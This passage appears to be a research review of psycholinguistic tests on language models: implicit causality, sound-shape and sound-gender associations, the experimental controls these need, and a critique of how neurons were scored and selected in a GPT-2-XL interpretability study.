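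Researchers had tested implicit causality on language models before ChatGPT existed, including close relatives of GPT-2-XL. Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, started from a human study of 305 English verbs. In that study, 96 people completed sentences like "John praised Mary because…", and the researchers gave each verb a score based on how often the continuation referred to the subject ($s$) or to the object ($o$):

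$$\text{bias} = 100 \times \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

A score of 100 means that everyone continued with the subject, and −100 means that everyone continued with the object. When people were tested, about half the verbs had positive scores and about half had negative ones.

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues calculated the same score for six English models. They made 200 versions of each sentence with different names, some with a man as the subject and some with a woman, and recorded which pronoun the model gave a higher probability in each version. One of the models was GPT2-M, which has the same design as GPT-2-XL and about a quarter of its parameters.

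GPT2-M and BERT, a Google model that fills in gaps in a text, favoured the object for almost every verb. They may still distinguish between verbs such as *scare* and *fear*, because the score counts only which pronoun is more probable. If a model strongly prefers the person mentioned last, the object can win every time, giving every verb a score of −100, even though the verb shifts the probabilities a little. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues therefore also analysed the results after subtracting each model's average preference, a step that item pairs make unnecessary. They concluded that all six models encode the verb's bias but use it to different degrees.

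The study also supports using next-token probabilities to measure implicit causality. After "because", people began with "he" or "she" 94% of the time, and one of those two words was GPT2-M's top prediction in every sentence. The next token is much less suited to measuring the gender of Pelcra.

In a second experiment, the explanation went against the expectation set up by the verb. *Criticise* leads readers to expect an explanation about its object, so readers of "John criticised Mary because he was fed up" have to revise that expectation. People work out who "he" is in such sentences correctly but more slowly. The models with a strong verb bias tended to make errors, which suggests that they gave the verb too much weight relative to the rest of the sentence.

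According to Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, Davis and van Schijndel (2020) found some implicit causality in GPT-2-XL's internal representations, but it only weakly influenced the model's choice of pronoun. Three years later, the effect was strong in ChatGPT and Vicuna, chatbots that write whole sentences. They treated the object as the cause 95% and 89% of the time, respectively, after verbs like *fear*, and almost never after verbs like *scare*.

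### Sounds and shapes in models that see

A text-only model has no access to sounds or shapes, so models that process images or speech allow a closer copy of the human experiment. The results so far are mixed and depend heavily on the test.

*Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) reviews conflicting results from models that combine text and images. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) reported strong evidence for the effect in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared invented words, and images generated from those words, with English adjectives such as "sharp" and "curved". Iida and Funakura (2024) repeated this with Japanese models and found no effect, although Japanese speakers showed the strongest effect of any group in a study of 25 languages.

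Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect the adjectives are the problem. A language's vocabulary has its own regularities between form and meaning, which may not follow the universal pattern. For instance, the sound *p* usually suggests something spiky, but Japanese has *pocha-pocha* for "chubby" and *puku-puku* for "puffing up". A test that relies on adjectives may therefore measure what a model has learned about the vocabulary more than how it associates sounds with shapes.

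Their own experiment stayed closer to the human one. They used pairs of images that differed only in whether the outline was curved or jagged, and recorded which label two versions of CLIP gave the highest probability for each image. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the matching label for both images. With real adjectives as labels, the models were correct in roughly 80% of cases, so they could tell the shapes apart. With invented words, they did not consistently do better than chance. A second method, which maps the parts of an image that most influence the model, also showed no sign that the words directed the model to the relevant shape.

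### Sounds and shapes in models that hear

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, tested eight models on recordings of human speech. Four also accept images, so they could do the classic task of hearing *bouba* or *kiki* and choosing between a round shape and a spiky one. The researchers ran this task with prompts in 25 languages and analysed the ten in which the models gave the most usable answers.

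| | *bouba* → round shape | *kiki* → spiky shape |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 67% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 18% | 77% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a proprietary Google model, had a perfect score. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the three open models all failed, two of them for clear reasons. Gemma chose whichever shape came first on every trial, and Qwen3-Omni chose the spiky shape 80% of the time, regardless of the audio.

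MiniCPM-o seems to show a weak version of the effect, at least for these two recordings. It scored about 65%. Part of that score has been attributed to its habit of picking the first shape, which it did on 70% of trials, but each shape came first on half of the trials, so this habit alone would produce a score of 50%.

Gemini's perfect score is less impressive because *bouba* and *kiki* are famous. In a larger test, the models heard 536 invented words and rated each for roundness and spikiness on seven-point scales. People's average ratings are reliable enough that a model could in principle reach a correlation of 0.84 with them, but Gemini reached 0.39. Qwen3-Omni did best, with 0.47, although it had failed the matching task. Three of the eight models showed no significant correlation.

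GPT-Audio-1.5, an OpenAI model that does not accept images, shows the same contrast. When it only had to say whether recordings of *bouba* and *kiki* sounded round or pointed, it was right every time in eight of the ten languages, but its ratings of the 536 words correlated at just 0.23 with people's. Tsai and colleagues think Gemini plausibly recognised the two well-known words and answered from knowledge about them. An experiment with only those two words cannot rule this out. A model that does well on *maluma* and *takete* may likewise have recognised them.

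The models' weakness is in how they process sound. The four models with vision rated 90 shapes shown without words, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.94 or higher. People's judgments of spoken words follow spectral tilt, which is how quickly a sound's energy falls off from low to high frequencies. None of the models' judgments tracked this cue to any useful extent.

The researchers also converted Qwen3-Omni's residual stream into a provisional answer after each layer. For both spoken words and shapes, no clear rating emerged until the last four to six layers. The ratings for shapes then separated into low and high, as people's do, but the ratings for spoken words barely separated.

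### Masculine and feminine sounds

The name experiments all used models from the first generation of chatbots. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, though without names or pronouns. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni whether invented words such as *lah-mo* suggested one quality or its opposite, for example sharp or round, or masculine or feminine.

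The right answers came from an earlier study of people, which had estimated how far each type of speech sound pushes a word towards one quality or the other. Jeong and colleagues averaged these estimates over the four sounds in each word and dropped words whose average was close to neutral. Each model received the words in ordinary spelling, in phonetic symbols separated by spaces, and as synthetic speech. Guessing would be right about half the time.

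| Model | Sharp or round: spelling / symbols / speech | Masculine or feminine: spelling / symbols / speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% / 77% / 63% | 69% / 78% / 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% / 73% / 57% | 67% / 65% / 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 54% / 73% / 58% | 62% / 67% / 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 56% / 73% / 54% | 58% / 57% / 72% |

For sharp and round, every model did best with phonetic symbols and clearly worse with speech, which fits the finding that speech models miss the relevant features of the sound. Phonetic symbols may work better than ordinary spelling because the spaces between them give the model one sound at a time, whereas the tokenizer can split an ordinarily spelled word anywhere. Text about phonetics in the training data, where such symbols are common, may also help.

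The pattern is different for masculine and feminine, where three of the four models did best with speech. GPT-4o scored 83%, which is high for a task on which people disagree. On a related measure where chance is about 0.5, GPT-4o scored 0.82, while ten graduate students who heard a small sample of the words, some invented and some real, scored 0.63. The right answers are averages over many raters, and any one listener will differ from the average, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4o is better than people at judging gender from sound.

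These results show that newer models associate sounds with gender outside the context of names. But they don't show whether ending in a vowel or a consonant matters, as in Pelcra and Pelcrad, because all the invented words end in a vowel (their form is consonant-vowel-consonant-vowel). The models must have relied on other features.

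## Controls needed before the behaviour is called human-like

GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and Vicuna all use "she" more often after Pelcra than after Pelcrad, as people do. Whether this makes them human-like depends on what "human-like" means, and researchers use the term for claims of very different strength.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

The weakest claim is that the model's responses change in the same direction as people's. ChatGPT met this standard in ten of twelve experiments. Duan and colleagues applied the same standard to GPT-2-XL when they tested whether the average logit difference was above zero.

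A stronger claim is that the effect also has a similar size and a similar pattern across items. For example, the names people most often take for women's would also be the ones the model most often takes for women's. A model's effect can go in the same direction as the human one but differ in size. In one experiment from HLB, the benchmark by Duan and colleagues, participants read a sentence in which "post" meant a job, and later gave the first word that "post" brought to mind. Their answers related to jobs 20% of the time, compared with 18% when the earlier sentence had said "job" instead of "post". For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 52% and 38%, so the effect was 2 percentage points in people and 14 in the model.

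HLB scores the match item by item. If $P$ is the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ that of the model's answers, and $M$ the average of the two, the score is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{KL}(P \parallel M) + \text{KL}(Q \parallel M)\right]$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Identical distributions score 1. A high score doesn't show that the model has the effect, though. Suppose a model ignores the endings of names and uses "she" for 30% of them. Compared with the human averages of 54% and 7%, it scores about 0.94 (with logarithms to base 2). ChatGPT, whose gap between the two kinds of name is almost exactly the human one, scores 0.97. A claim about size and pattern therefore needs the gap as well as the match.

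GPT-2-XL's effect was roughly a third the size of the human one. The human rates correspond to a log ratio of 0.16 in favour of "she" after vowel endings and 2.59 in favour of "he" after consonant endings, which average 1.37. GPT-2-XL averaged 0.51 on the held-out sentences. The human figure covers whole completions and the model's covers only the next token, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio.

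The strongest claim is that the model and people respond alike for the same reason. Nobody can test this directly, because psychologists don't agree on the human reason, but researchers can test whether both responses depend on the same features of a name. An effect that goes in the same direction in the model and in people is enough to justify looking for neurons, but not to call them "language competence neurons", as the title of the GPT-2-XL study does. That term suggests knowledge of the kind people have, which would be wrong if the model's choice depends on something else.

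### Word pieces

Cai and colleagues themselves suggest a simple alternative explanation, that the model has learned that the token *ad* tends to end men's names. They suggest a similar explanation for shapes, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split *kiki* into *k* and *iki*, and *k* may occur more often near words for spiky things.

They also suggest that the association is not reducible to tokens, because models encode some information about the letters inside them. Models learn this even though nothing in the input shows that *ad* consists of an *a* and a *d*. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) describes a probe that was trained to spell part of a model's vocabulary from the model's internal representations and could then recover much of the spelling of other tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, also found that models learn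 a good deal about letters. They propose that models learn this partly because words with certain letters in common tend to share meanings or grammatical roles, and partly because tokenizers split related strings in different ways, which gives indirect evidence about what the pieces contain.

A later experiment supports the role of meaning. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) reports on models trained without splitting words into pieces. A probe predicted whether a word contained a given letter with 61.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 57.5% when the researchers grouped the words by the neighbouring letter, so that the probe could rely less on familiar letter pairs.

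All of this is evidence that a model has the information, but the model may not use it to choose a pronoun. According to the subtitle of *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), language models show little of the sensitivity to parts of words that governs how people process invented words. One possible reason is that tokens don't overlap. A person who reads Pelcrad can respond to *cra*, *rad* and *ad* at once, while the tokenizer splits the name in only one way.

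However, the model's response probably doesn't depend only on the last piece. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models combine pieces into representations of whole words, and that they distinguish real words from nonwords made by shuffling real words' pieces. It is less clear how they process a nonword that looks like a name.

The direct control is to change how the name is split into tokens while keeping its spelling the same. With an open model, a researcher can bypass the tokenizer and supply the pieces, for example *Pel-cr-ad* in one test, *Pel-c-rad* in another, and single letters in a third. The model's preference for "he" should weaken without the token *ad* if it depends on that token, but survive if it depends on the final consonant. Because unfamiliar splits may disturb the model in other ways, the researcher would also split Pelcra in the same ways and compare the gap between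 the two names.

A statistical version of this control takes less work. The researcher counts how often each final token ends women's and men's names, then tests whether a vowel ending still predicts "she" among names whose final tokens are equally associated with women's names.

Neither Cai and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues report a control of this kind. GPT-2-XL also has a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5, so it may not split *Pelcrad* into *Pel-cr-ad*. The effect occurs in both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, which split text differently, and this is some indirect evidence against the word-piece account. But most ways of splitting a name leave a final piece that is associated with gender, so the account could still explain the effect in both models.

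### Letters or sounds

A model trained only on text may not need to hear an English name to infer its gender, because the last letter is often a strong clue. In US records of about 350 million births, 34.7% of girls had names ending in *a*, compared with 1% of boys (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021, *What's in a Name?*). Since the records contain nearly equal numbers of girls and boys, about 97% of the babies whose names end in *a* are girls.

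The broader rule that names ending in a vowel suggest women and names ending in a consonant suggest men is much weaker. Mueller and Stumme (2016) report in *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* that it holds for about 60% of North American names and 80% of German ones. They still rank the ending as the strongest of the cues they considered, and one of the few that a program can identify from the spelling alone.

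A model that prefers "she" for names ending in a vowel may have learned a rule about vowels in general or only about the letter *a*. The published examples hardly separate these hypotheses. The vowel-ending names include Pelcra, Corla, Steba, Hispa and Bontee, and a model that had learned only about *a* would do well on all of these except Bontee. Adding a name like Pelcro would help, because a general vowel rule predicts "she", while a model relying on similar real names, such as Marco and Leo, would predict "he".

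Separating spelling from sound takes names in which the two disagree. These invented ones show the design:

| | Ends in a vowel sound | Ends in a consonant sound |
|---|---|---|
| Last letter is a vowel | Pelcra | Pelcrade |
| Last letter is a consonant | Pelcrah | Pelcrad |

If the last letter matters, Pelcrade should behave like Pelcra. If the last sound matters, Pelcrah should.

A text-only model could learn from Sarah and Hannah that *-ah* is common in women's names, and would then treat Pelcrah as a woman's name, the expected answer, without knowing how it is pronounced. Hu and colleagues found that 78.7% of people in the records had names whose last two letters indicated one gender with a probability of at least 70%. A convincing test therefore needs names whose sound suggests one gender and whose last two or three letters, judged by real names, suggest the other. Such names are hard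 to find, though a researcher could search a pronouncing dictionary for rare spellings.

Neither Cai and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues report this control. The control would also be worth running on people, since the participants in the GPT-2-XL study read the names in an online survey. If people and the model both treated Pelcrade like Pelcra, "sound–gender association" would be a poor name for the effect, but the model's behaviour would be more human-like.

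### Resemblance to real names

Fredrickson's worry that people who read Corla think of Carla applies to models too. Duan, Li and Cai used an item list that pairs Steba with Steban, which is Esteban without its first letter.

One way to control for resemblance to real names is to score each invented name on how closely it resembles women's names rather than men's, and include that score in the statistical model alongside the ending. If the ending still predicts the pronoun, resemblance can't account for the whole effect.

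Bragoni and Cassani (2024), in *The Face of a Character Called Gmork*, show how such a covariate can work. They studied 179 names of fictional characters. Some were real names, some were ordinary words such as Bolt, and some were made up, like Gmork. Three hundred people had rated how well the names suited a male or female character. The covariate came from fastText, a program that represents a word by adding up its overlapping letter sequences, so that it can also represent words it has never met. For a name $n$, the score was

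$$s(n) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\cos(n, f) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\cos(n, g)$$

where $F$ contains words like "she", "woman" and "girl", $G$ contains words like "he", "man" and "boy", and the cosine measures how similar two words are in fastText's representation. Bragoni and Cassani then tested whether pictures that an image generator made from each name predicted people's ratings beyond what this score already explained. They did.

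For names like Pelcra, this covariate would control for too much. The letter sequences that fastText adds up include the ending, so if *-a* makes a name feminine, the score will already reflect that. Holding the score constant could then remove the effect under study. A better measure would compare invented names with real ones while ignoring the last letter or two.

Another option is to use names whose ending suggests one gender while the most similar familiar name suggests the other. Steba is a useful case because it resembles Esteban but has a typically feminine ending, though the published averages don't show which pronoun the models preferred for it. Boshua is less useful because a model could choose "he" from its last two letters without comparing the whole name to Joshua. Hu and colleagues found that 98.1% of people with names ending in *-ua* are male, largely because of Joshua.

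Cai and colleagues ran a partial check for shapes by asking ChatGPT whether each invented word was an English word. It accepted *maluma* in 8 of 20 trials, but leaving that word out barely changed the result. They report no similar check for the names.

### Names the model has already seen

ChatGPT's training text may have included the psychology papers that the experiments come from. Cai and colleagues therefore repeated each analysis, except one whose human study was still unpublished, without the items the original papers mention as examples. For names, they dropped Corla and Colark. ChatGPT's feminine rates on the remaining 15 items were 74% and 23%, a slightly larger gap than before, and Vicuna's were 39% and 2%. The implicit causality effect also remained, almost unchanged.

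Removing six well-known words reduced the shape effect, ChatGPT's gap between round-sounding and spiky-sounding words, from 30 percentage points to 22, though it remained significant. One of ChatGPT's ten successes depended on two of 54 questions. People are more likely to miss the error in a question about Snoopy if it calls him a cat than if it calls him a mouse, and ChatGPT seemed to share this tendency (p = .036). Without those two questions, the difference was no longer significant (p = .109). This may only mean that the effect was weak to begin with.

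Excluding examples rules out the explanation that the model had memorised the answers for those items, but the remaining names may have been in the training text too, in an appendix or a list of materials. The model may also have read about the finding itself. A textbook explaining that English speakers take names ending in *a* for women's could influence how a model treats every such name, including new ones. I doubt that this matters much for GPT-2-XL, because there is much more text about people called Anna and Maria than about psycholinguistics.

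Contamination is a bigger concern for current models, which may have seen the test items in training. Cai and colleagues put their materials online, and *MacBehaviour* prints several of the fragments, including one about Pelcra with a completion that calls her "she". GPT-2-XL has the advantage of predating both. For newer models, the best control is to generate fresh names by rule just before the test, which takes little effort and also removes the limit of 16 items. Where a model's training data are public, researchers can also search them for the names.

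### A general lean towards "he"

Language models can share people's default towards "he", and the average logit difference hides it. Let $b$ be this general lean and $e$ the influence of the ending. "She" then leads by $-b + e$ after Pelcra and by $-b - e$ after Pelcrad. The second value changes sign in the average, because the target there is "he", and the lean drops out:

$$\frac{(-b+e) - (-b-e)}{2} = e$$

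Three invented models show how much models with the same average can differ. Each percentage is "she" as a share of "she" and "he" combined.

| | "She" minus "he" after Pelcra | "She" minus "he" after Pelcrad | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.5 (62%) | −0.5 (38%) | 0.5 |
| Model B | −1.0 (27%) | −2.0 (12%) | 0.5 |
| Model C | +2.0 (88%) | +1.0 (73%) | 0.5 |

Model B prefers "he" after both names. If it always produced the more probable pronoun, it would write "he" every time, and an experimenter who read its completions would find no effect of the name's ending. Model C would write "she" every time, and only Model A would switch pronouns between the two names. All three models are equally sensitive to the ending, so the average is a sensible measure for finding neurons that respond to it, but it doesn't show which pronoun a model prefers after each name.

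Real models can look like Model B. Duan, Li and Cai measured token probabilities in three models and found that the feminine share was below half for both kinds of name in every model, although the name's ending had a clear effect. They report the share for each kind of name, so a reader can see both the lean away from the feminine and the effect of the ending.

For GPT-2-XL, Duan and colleagues report only the average over both endings, 0.51, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The test has 15 degrees of freedom, which fits 16 separate sentences, presumably eight with each ending. A lean towards "he" pushes the two groups apart and so increases the standard deviation, which means the lean can be at most about 1.15. With a lean that large, "he" would lead by 0.64 after vowel endings and by 1.66 after consonant endings, as in Model B. With no lean, "she" would lead by 0.51 after vowel endings,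 as in Model A. The published numbers are compatible with both cases.

The same reasoning suggests that the study may have understated its result. If the test did treat the sentences as independent, any lean would count as noise and make the effect harder to detect. Comparing each name with its partner would remove that noise. The p-value of .053 comes from a one-sided test and is weak evidence, but a paired analysis of the same data could well give a clearer answer either way.

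### The form of the question

Researchers can let a model complete a sentence freely, make it choose between two words, have it answer with a letter, or read off the probability of the next token. For names, the size of the effect varies between free completion and token probabilities. Format could matter even more when comparing names with shapes in GPT-2-XL, because the two tasks used different formats.

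GPT-2-XL only had to continue a sentence in the name task, but in the shape task it had to choose between "A" and "B", where one letter stood for round and the other for spiky. Duan and colleagues used letters because "spiky" is more than one token, so its probability is not directly comparable with that of "round". They switched the letters between trials, which cancels a preference for "A" or "B". But a model also has to understand that each letter stands for a shape, and GPT-2-XL was never trained to answer questions. If it can't use the letters, its average will be close to zero whatever it has learned about *maluma*.

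Asking a model to choose between numbered sentences can lower its score on a grammar test. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Qwen models on pairs like "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". In one test, the prompt numbered the two sentences and asked which was better, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "1" and "2". On syntax, the models were right only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of the sentences themselves. These models were newer and several times larger than GPT-2-XL, and half of them were chat models.

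According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show an ability to track other people's false beliefs in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. The survey also warns against comparing people and models under unequal conditions, such as when people receive instructions and practice trials and a model gets neither.

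The control is to run both tasks in both formats. The shape task could use a fragment like "The maluma had a shape that was very" and compare single-token words such as "round" and "sharp". The name task could use a multiple-choice question about whether Pelcra is (A) a woman or (B) a man. If the name effect vanished when GPT-2-XL had to answer with letters, its failure on shapes would not be evidence about whether it links sounds with shapes. Duan and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so their conclusion that the model lacks this ability, and has no specialised neurons for it, depends partly on an untested format.

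### Statistical regularities and competence

He and colleagues also object to the whole approach, arguing that behavioural tests of language models measure performance, not competence. In linguistics, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar, and performance is what the speaker does with it under the constraints of actual use. A model may give good answers because it has picked up statistical correlations, which creates an illusion of understanding. On this view, a model's use of "she" after Pelcra reflects word statistics and should not be called competence.

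They propose looking inside the model instead. For each layer, they trained a probe to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones from the model's internal state at the last token. They then reduced the probe's score according to how well the same kind of probe did with random vectors. For syntax, the result was 97%, compared with 56.1% from asking the model. They conclude that the models' competence is greater than their performance.

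This result only weakly supports the objection. In the experiment, behaviour made models look *less* capable than they are, whereas the objection was that it makes them look more capable. The study's measure of competence is also open to doubt, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The study covered grammar and everyday concepts, where one sentence in each pair is correct. Pelcra has no correct pronoun, so it is hard to say what competence would be here beyond having the association.

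The more basic reply is that people may rely on the same regularities. The small neural network from 1999 could classify most English names from their sounds alone. In Bragoni and Cassani's study, the fastText score, which is based only on the statistics of letters and words in a large body of text, was by far the strongest predictor of how masculine or feminine people found a name (its partial effect size was between 0.71 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). The sample mixed real and made-up names, and they found no sign that the relationship depended on the type of name. If people judge names by regularities they have picked up from other names, it makes little sense to disqualify a model for doing so. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar mistake, anthropocentric bias, which includes holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

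I find this reply convincing against the general objection, but it doesn't establish that the effect has the same cause in the model and in people. People may have learned regularities in final sounds, final letters or whole names, while the model may have learned regularities in tokens. Two learners who picked up different regularities from the same names would agree on Pelcra and Pelcrad but disagree on Pelcrah, Pelcro or a Pelcrad split into unusual tokens.

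Implicit causality has fewer rival explanations because its sentences use familiar names and common verbs, so word pieces, silent letters and similarity to Esteban hardly matter. The general bias towards "he" also matters less, since Cai and colleagues made the man the subject in some items and the object in others. The main remaining rival explanation is a learned preference for one position in the sentence, which researchers could test with passive sentences.

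## How candidate neurons are scored and selected

Duan and colleagues estimated how much switching off each neuron would shrink GPT-2-XL's preference for "she" after the name Pelcra. Their formula needs only one forward and one backward pass per sentence. Measuring these effects directly by switching off each neuron in turn would take almost five million runs of the model, because it has 307,200 neurons and the half of the name task used for selection has 16 sentences.

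### The attribution score

The score of neuron $n$ is

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_n^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial a_n^{(i)}} \log\frac{p(\text{target}^{(i)})}{p(\text{distractor}^{(i)})}$$

where $N$ is the number of probing items and $a_n^{(i)}$ is the neuron's activation on item $i$. The logarithm is the logit difference. Its derivative, or gradient, is a slope: it gives the rate at which the logit difference rises as the neuron becomes more active. A positive score means that the neuron favours the target on balance, and a negative score means that it favours the distractor.

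Multiplying the activation by the slope gives an estimate of what ablation would do. Write $D(a)$ for the logit difference on one item when the neuron has activation $a$. If $D$ were a straight line with slope $D'(a)$, then

$$D(0) = D(a) - a\,D'(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D(2a) = D(a) + a\,D'(a)$$

Setting the neuron to zero lowers the logit difference by $a\,D'(a)$, and doubling it raises the difference by the same amount. For example, if the logit difference is 0.7, the activation 1.5 and the slope 0.4, setting the neuron to zero should reduce the difference to 0.1 and doubling it should increase the difference to 1.3.

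The score is the sum of these amounts over all items, so dividing it by $N$ gives the predicted change in the average logit difference. That average was 0.49 on the 16 probing sentences for names, so a neuron that accounted for all of it would need a score of about 7.8.

Since $D$ is a curve, the estimate is reliable only where $D$ is nearly straight between zero and twice the activation. One sign that the estimate is unreliable is that doubling the activations changes the effect much more than ablating the neurons does, as happened with the top 50 neurons for implicit causality.

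Scores based on slopes can also miss neurons that back each other up. Suppose two earlier neurons are both active, and either one alone is enough to make a later neuron respond fully. A small change in either one makes no difference, so both slopes are close to zero and both neurons get a negligible score, even though removing the two together would destroy the effect.

### A worked example

Three invented neurons can serve as an example, with the name pair Pelcra and Pelcrad. The *he* neuron favours "he" after any name. The vowel neuron favours "she", but is active only after names that end in a vowel. The Pelcrad neuron strongly favours "he" after Pelcrad, perhaps because it responds to names that look like Conrad, and is inactive for every other name in the experiment.

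| | Activation after Pelcra / Pelcrad | Change in "she" minus "he" per unit of activation | Contribution after Pelcra | Contribution after Pelcrad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *He* neuron | 2.0 / 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Vowel neuron | 1.5 / 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Pelcrad neuron | 0 / 4.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The *he* neuron scores zero because the target changes from "she" to "he" between the two names, so the neuron's two contributions have opposite signs and cancel. Removing the neuron would make "she" more likely after both names but leave the average logit difference unchanged.

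The cancellation works only if the probing half contains equal numbers of vowel and consonant endings. With nine vowel and seven consonant endings, the *he* neuron would score −1.6. Switching "A" and "B" between trials in the shape task protects the selection in the same way.

The Pelcrad neuron ranks first, although it has nothing to do with endings in general. Using more items reduces this problem. Over eight pairs, the vowel neuron would score 4.8 if it behaved the same way each time, while the Pelcrad neuron would stay at 2.0. But if the Pelcrad neuron had contributed 5 on its one item, it would still rank first, because a sum doesn't distinguish one large effect from many small ones.

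Duan and colleagues ranked neurons by the sum of their contributions across pairs. A *t*-statistic, which divides a neuron's average contribution per pair by the standard error of that average, would distinguish the vowel neuron from a neuron that contributes in only one pair. It would be far higher for the vowel neuron, since it equals exactly 1 for a neuron that contributes in only one pair, however large the contribution.

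### Direct and total effects

Duan and colleagues describe the score ambiguously. They say they calculated this "accumulative direct effect" by projecting the neuron's activation onto the direction of interest in the final residual stream, but the formula, read in the usual way, gives a different quantity.

A neuron can influence the pronoun by two routes. Its output stays in the residual stream and helps to determine the final logits, which is its direct effect. Later layers also read the stream, and their outputs change in response. The total effect includes both routes. In the notation used earlier for the residual stream $h$ and the output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, the two estimates for a neuron $j$ in layer $k$ are

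$$\text{direct} = a_j\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{j}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial h_L} \qquad\qquad \text{total} = a_j\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{j}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial h_k}$$

A neuron's direct effect uses the gradient at the end of the model, and its total effect uses the gradient just after the neuron's own layer. The two are identical for a neuron in the last layer but can be very different for one in layer 20. Suppose a layer 20 neuron adds only 0.1 to the logit difference in favour of "she" by itself, but also activates a neuron in layer 40 that adds another 0.5. Its direct effect is 0.1 and its total effect is 0.6.

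The formula contains an ordinary gradient with respect to the neuron's activation. A standard backward pass computes this gradient through all the later layers, so the formula as written gives the total effect. It would give the direct effect only if the calculation held the later layers fixed.

Duan and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Transformer Debugger* for the definition, a tool for investigating questions such as why a small language model outputs one token instead of another. The citation doesn't settle which definition they used, because the tool computes both quantities. Its file *direct_effects.py* defines a direct effect as the product of what a component writes to the residual stream and the gradient at the stream just before the point of interest. When that point is the model's output, the gradient is taken at the final residual stream, which matches the wording of the GPT-2-XL study.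 The file *edge_attribution.py* defines a component's attribution as its activation times its gradient, which matches the study's formula. The comments in that file distinguish the two, equating gradients with total derivatives and direct writes with partial derivatives.

The total effect better predicts the result of ablating a neuron, because removing the neuron also changes the outputs of later layers. The direct effects of all the model's components, however, add up to the logit difference if the final normalisation is treated as fixed, so each neuron can be assigned a share of it. Total effects count some contributions twice. In the example above, the 0.5 would be included in the scores of both the layer 20 neuron and the layer 40 neuron.

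Either ranking is a legitimate way to choose candidates, since the ablation on held-out items tests the selected neurons, but the two rankings favour different kinds of neuron. The logits for the pronoun depend only on the final residual stream at the last token before it. A neuron that detects the vowel at the tokens of *Pelcra* can influence the pronoun only if attention carries its output forward, so its activation there has no direct effect on the logits. A ranking by direct effect will therefore miss this neuron and favour those that write the pronoun preference at the last token. A ranking by total effect can find both kinds if the calculation includes the tokens of the name. The formula uses one activation per item, but a neuron has a separate activation at every token, and Duan and colleagues don't specify which one they used.

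If the study selected neurons by their direct effects, it would be risky to conclude that those neurons hold what the model has learned about names, because the method would have excluded neurons that only recognise a name's ending.

### Why half the items are held out

With so many neurons and so few sentences, some neurons will score well by luck. As a rough calculation, suppose no neuron had anything to do with gender, and each neuron's contribution to each sentence was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0025. Summed over all 307,200 neurons, this noise would give the logit difference a standard deviation of about 1.4 across sentences, which is what GPT-2-XL showed on the probing sentences. The 50 highest-scoring neurons would then appear to raise the average logit difference by about 0.12, a quarter of the model's actual 0.49, even though they would have no average effect on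 new sentences.

Real neurons contribute much less evenly than this, with a few having large effects, so luck could account for more than a quarter.

Ablating the selected neurons on the probing items would hardly be a test, because the score already predicts how far ablation will lower the logit difference on those items. The result would mainly show whether the straight-line estimate was accurate. Ablating them on the testing items avoids this circularity. The Pelcrad neuron, for example, could rank in the top 50 on the probing items, but removing it would change nothing on names it doesn't respond to.

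Testing on held-out items does not rule out a neuron that produces the effect for the wrong reason on every name, such as one that makes "she" more likely for anyone who seems to be a woman.

A single split also doesn't show whether the other half of the items would have produced the same neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) checked this for their own selection method by running it separately on two halves of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two selections overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the grammatical phenomenon. Duan and colleagues report no such comparison. With 16 sentences in each half, the overlap for names would probably be lower.

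### The top 5 and the top 50

Duan and colleagues chose the top 5 neurons because these contributed disproportionately more than the rest. They give no comparable reason for the cutoff at 50, which looks like a round number chosen to include more of the lower-ranked neurons.

Ranking the neurons produces a top 50 whether or not the model shows the effect. On the probing items for shapes, GPT-2-XL's average logit difference was −0.15, slightly against the human pattern. The procedure still selected 50 neurons that favoured the human answer, but the rest of the model outweighed them.

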